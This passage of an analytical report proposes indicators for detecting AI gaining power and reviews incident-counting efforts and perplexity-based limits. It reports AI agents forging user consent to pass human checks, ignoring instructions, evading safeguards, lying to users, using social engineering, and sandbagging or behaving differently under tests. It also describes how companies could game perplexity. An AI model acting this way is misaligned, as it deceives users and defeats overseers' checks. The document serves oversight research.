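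National politicians have been even slower. In September 2026 the White House and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could discover problems companies would rather ignore, but a voluntary agreement gives the auditors little protection if a company or a president loses interest.

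Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. In early December, the news site Transformer described three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. None is law. Most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would not take effect for 18 months. At the current pace, the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter would quadruple in that time.

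Some AI companies now say they want to slow down too. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits only when safeguards are good enough. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but warned that companies could easily game this measure.

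These proposals assume that one company can achieve little alone, so they accept much of the competition argument. But they also suggest a way around it, because if all the leading companies waited, none would lose its place, and the concentration of computing capacity would make cheating easier to detect. Developers in other countries would still have to join or be far enough behind not to matter.

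More capable AI could strengthen or weaken opposition. Each visible advance gives more people a reason to object, as Jedlička expects. But advances also make strikes less effective and restrictions more damaging to the country that imposes them. A planning board's power to refuse a building permit may outlast workers' power to strike, because it does not depend on their labour being useful.

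## Which indicators would show AI gaining power?

Opposition to AI works only while people still have the means to refuse, so they need to notice a shift in power before it is complete. Most figures that governments and companies publish about AI measure how fast the industry is growing, but an industry can grow quickly without taking decisions away from anyone.

### What a useful indicator must do

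Useful indicators of AI's power measure its influence, whereas adoption figures, the most common statistics about AI, measure only its use. Suppose 95% of one company's staff use a chatbot to tidy up their emails. At another company hardly anyone uses AI, but an AI agent places every order, and no manager could overrule it without stopping production. An adoption survey would rank the first company far higher, although AI has real power only at the second.

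RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* recommends tracking the human share of *decisive coalitions*, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. This is closer to a measure of influence than the share of seats is. On a five-member credit committee that decides by majority, two AI members can't approve a loan unless at least one person agrees, but three can if they vote together. Each new AI member adds 20 percentage points to AI's share of the seats, but only the third ends people's ability to block a loan.

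An indicator must also change early enough for people to respond. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators among the reasons organizations lose control. Suppose a government publishes a figure nine months late, then needs 18 months to pass a law and three years to train staff to take the work back. The figure would have to change more than five years before the loss becomes permanent. Unemployment among clerks would probably rise too late, because the people who could have trained the new staff would already have left.

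*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may still have effective decision rights, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Indicators should track all three, since they can weaken long before anyone needs them. RAND therefore recommends that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. For instance, a tax office could process one week's returns each year without AI and record how long it took to clear the backlog.

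An indicator should be hard to manipulate. An agency that likes its software can truthfully report that an official approves every decision, even if each approval takes two seconds. Auditors would learn more by planting decisions they know are wrong and counting how many the officials catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags.

AI agents can also distort a count of human approvals by faking them. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes agents that made up a user's consent or forged authorization to get past a human check. The count would have included those as human decisions.

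### Indicators for each channel

The table gives two or three indicators for each channel. The data on news come from the Reuters Institute, an Oxford research centre that surveys news habits in 48 markets every year. The last column is based on judgment, since nobody has observed a society in which AI took power.

| Channel | Indicator | Data source | Latest reading | Result that should cause concern |
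| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic | Labour share of national income | National accounts | About 55% in the United States | A fall of several points in a few years while output grows |
| Economic | Spending and assets that AI can commit without a person's approval | Company audits, bank records | No national figure; some of Lio's customers allow hundreds of thousands of dollars per negotiation | AI commits most of an industry's spending, and companies could not return to human buyers within weeks |
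| Ideological | People who get news from chatbots every week | Reuters Institute survey | 7% in 2025 | Most people rely on one or two companies' models and rarely check other sources |
| Ideological | Conversations in which AI may replace a user's own value judgments | Developers' studies of transcripts | Severe potential in more than 1 in 10,000 Claude conversations (December 2025) | A rising share, especially if users act on the AI's judgments |
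| Military | Armed force that one commander can use without anyone else's consent | Weapons inventories, inspections | No public figure | Enough to hold a capital for a few days |
| Military | Number of people who must agree before armed machines operate at home | Laws, standing orders, exercises | No public figure | A handful, all chosen by the same leader |
| Political | Official decisions made without effective human review | Audits with planted errors | No national figure; in Michigan, the computer alone made about 64% of the fraud accusations that the state later reviewed | Officials miss most planted errors in decisions that can ruin someone |
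| Political | Courts' and parliaments' ability to check the government | Global State of Democracy Indices | Separate scores for 174 countries, up to 2025 | Scores fall after a government automates its ministries |
| Political | Time an agency needs to resume work without AI | Regular drills | No public figure | Longer than people can manage without the service |

The gaps in the evidence are largest where the stakes are highest. For military power, outsiders have to draw inferences from scattered facts. In the war on Iran, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. How long people could consider each target depends on how many officers shared the approvals. If 100 officers had divided them evenly and worked the full 24 hours, each would have had almost two and a half hours per target. Without the actual number of officers, we cannot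 tell whether people were exercising judgment or approving strikes without thinking.

Military indicators also need absolute thresholds. Autonomous weapons that make up only 1% of an army's strength might still be enough for a coup if they are in the capital and one person controls them. Governments have good reasons to keep their weapons inventories secret, but they could show the lists to a parliamentary committee that includes the opposition.

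By contrast, statisticians measure the labour share regularly, and in the earlier model it tracks how much workers could achieve by refusing to work. But it also moves with rents, oil prices and the strength of trade unions, so a fall is not evidence about AI until someone has ruled out those causes.

The share of people who get news from chatbots measures use rather than influence. Researchers could measure influence more directly by tracking which issues worry users before and after a developer updates its model. If that model's users begin to worry about different issues, while users of a rival's model don't, the update is a likely cause. Researchers would need advance notice of updates, which developers might prefer not to give.

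### Counting incidents

Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory. Daily News reports that it began in February 2026 with money from the UK AI Security Institute. It looks for *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that conflict with what its users or developers want. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, explain how the method works:

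1. Software searches X, the social network, for posts that combine terms about AI with terms about scheming. It keeps only those with a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation.
2. It screens out irrelevant posts.
3. It scores the rest out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour.
4. It merges reports of the same event and counts those that score 5 or more.

Researchers found 698 incidents in 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. None of the incidents were catastrophic, but some involved agents that ignored direct instructions, got around safeguards and lied to users.

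The method avoids two weaknesses of older databases, which rely heavily on news reports. Journalists tend to cover incidents that are dramatic or involve a death, and a report can take months to reach a database. The method also avoids a problem with laboratory tests, where a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested.

Incidents grew about 2.9 times as fast as general discussion of scheming. This comparison is a sensible check on whether people were simply talking more about scheming, but it does not account for growth in the use of agents. If agent use had grown fivefold in those months, as incidents did, each agent would have been no more likely to misbehave than before. A rate per million agent tasks would settle this, but only the developers could supply the number of tasks.

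The Observatory's count misses incidents that nobody posts on X. Ministries and armies don't post their transcripts, and users can't report a deception they haven't noticed. If models became better at scheming, the count could even fall. It is therefore useful for showing that a behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but it is poor evidence that a behaviour has stopped.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* puts incidents on a scale with five warning levels. Level 0 means no signs of loss of control, Level 1 means signs only in experiments, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. In one, a Claude agent used social engineering (deceiving people to get access) during a security test that the UK AI Security Institute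 had permitted.

Both instruments are mainly relevant to an AI takeover, because they are meant to detect systems that might resist when people try to withdraw the systems' power. During gradual disempowerment, every agent could follow its instructions, and the number of incidents might stay at zero.

### Three indices

Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring human disempowerment directly. They want metrics for business, culture and politics, according to The Decoder's *Study warns creeping AI development could lead to our gradual disempowerment*. One of them, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, discussed several projects with the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025. Wiblin's published summary includes a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people lose over time.

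Anyone who builds such an index has to decide whether to combine the channels into one number, which could hide a weakness in one of them. Suppose the index rates human influence in each of the four channels from 0 to 100. A country with 65 in every channel has the same average as one with 80 in three channels and 20 in the military channel. In the second country, a few people with automated weapons might be able to override everyone else's influence in the other three channels.

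International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) describes a project that avoids this by publishing no overall score. It covers 174 countries from 1975 to 2025 and combines 155 indicators into separate measures of representation, rights, the rule of law and participation. The indicators come from expert surveys, researchers' coding of laws and events, and observed facts such as turnout. Most yearly scores have uncertainty estimates, so users can judge whether a small change is meaningful.

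These indices have the advantage of tracking whether people control their government, so nobody has to predict how AI might weaken that control. One of them, Effective Parliament, measures how far a legislature can oversee the executive. But an expert might still give a parliament the same high score if AI assistants wrote both the members' questions and the ministers' answers. National scores can also hide what happens in a single agency. A scheme like Robodebt might barely change the score of a country with free elections and independent courts.

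The Anthropic Economic Index, launched in February 2025, covers AI in much more detail but has much less information about power. Anthropic uses software to match large samples of Claude conversations to work tasks on a US Department of Labor list. It also records whether users worked through a task with Claude or handed it over. The share of conversations in which users delegated a whole task rose from 27% to 39% over about eight months, ending in September 2025.

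*Metrics to Track Human Influence*, an online list of research gaps, includes Anthropic's index as a resource. But people who hand over a task can keep their influence, since they may read the result carefully and reject it. The index can also give a conversation that picks the supplier for a $10 million contract the same weight as one that plans a birthday party. It covers only Anthropic's products, and Anthropic chooses what to publish. The index would be a better measure of power if it included how often people changed or rejected what Claude proposed, and how much money depended on those proposals.

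### Capability is only an early warning

Developers and researchers have far better data on what AI can do than on what people let it decide. As AI becomes more capable, replacing people becomes more tempting and the results become harder to check, so the other indicators should be reviewed more often. But a system's political power depends on what it is allowed to decide. Robodebt's mediocre system had a great deal of power, while a model that could run a ministry has none if it remains in a laboratory.

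The fastest-moving capability measure in late 2026 was *pretraining loss*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens in the test, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A perfect predictor would score 0, so lower is better.

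Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Until early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't show who controls the models, but it would mean that a government planning to check its ministries' dependence on AI every three years should probably check every year instead.

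### How a company could game perplexity

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published those figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to argue for perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. He wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

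Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but pointed out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

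| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. A company could therefore stay within the limit by focusing on reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could increase the risk that models act against people's intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

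A company could also make its model's perplexity look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite, and it would rank as the weakest model in the world by this measure.

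A less conspicuous trick would be to add one meaningless token and train the model to assign it 20% of the probability at every step. Every real token would then have 80% of its former probability, which raises log-perplexity by −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. A model at 0.69, inside Pachocki's range, would score about 0.91 and look slightly weaker than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The company could later set the model to ignore the extra token, with no loss of performance.

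Even honest companies would get figures that are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170, the one that splits the page into 1,300 tokens scores 0.90 and the one that splits it into 1,800 scores 0.65. A company close to a limit could switch to longer tokens and appear to move away from it. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this loophole.

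No company has had a reason to do any of this yet, because no such limit exists. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its flaws. They expect auditors who read the training code to notice crude tricks, and worry more about cases where nobody can say whether a change is gaming the limit, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. They also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods that they can't use under the limit, so capability could jump when the limit is lifted or somebody breaks it.

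Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly plans to watch AI's share of the work of developing new models and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI. These measures are closer to influence than perplexity is. But a model that recognizes a capability test might deliberately do badly on it. Kaplan also wants independent auditors inside the companies to verify the figures for models that outsiders can't access.

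People would have a reason to game indicators of AI power as soon as anything depended on them. If a law required a person to approve every benefit decision, an agency could hire a few people to click "approve" all day. Auditors could test whether these people catch errors planted in fake cases. This test is harder to game because the agency doesn't know which cases are fake, but it works only if the auditors don't answer to the agency.

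### When two indicators disagree

Suppose the share of a country's national income that goes to workers stays at about 55% for five years, while the share of company purchasing that AI does without human approval rises from 5% to 40%. A minister could cite the steady income share as proof that nothing has changed, while a critic could cite the rise in AI purchasing as proof that AI is taking over the economy.

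The figures are compatible because buyers are a small part of the workforce. Say national income is $1,000 billion and workers receive $550 billion of it, of which buyers earn 1%, or $5.5 billion. If AI replaces 80% of the buyers and all their wages turn into profits, the labour share falls by 0.44 percentage points, to about 54.6%. An ordinary recession can move it further. But if companies buy $900 billion of goods and services from each other, AI now commits $360 billion of that spending. The labour share barely reflects this change, though the minister can still learn from it that the economy continues to need workers and that they could still strike.

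To help interpret the purchasing figure, the government could pick 50 companies at random and pay them to buy without AI for a month. If they got most of what they needed, companies could still take back the purchasing power they had delegated to AI, and the rise from 5% to 40% would mainly show that the agents were good at their job. If half the factories ran short of parts, companies could no longer easily take that power back.

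Who provides the agents would also matter. If a single vendor's system committed half of the $360 billion, a few of its executives could decide which suppliers survived, even if every company passed its drill. That would be a warning sign that a small group was gaining power, and a competition authority could act on it without settling any question about the labour share.

The purchasing figure and the labour share (wages as a share of income) might not disagree for long. Agents that choose suppliers may later choose factories, and factories designed for robots would reduce the labour share years afterwards. Statisticians could look for this by comparing companies. If the labour share fell first in the companies that had handed over purchasing earliest, the purchasing figure would have been the early warning. If the labour share fell equally everywhere, another cause would be more likely.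 But companies that had failed the drill should start training buyers without waiting for the labour share to change.
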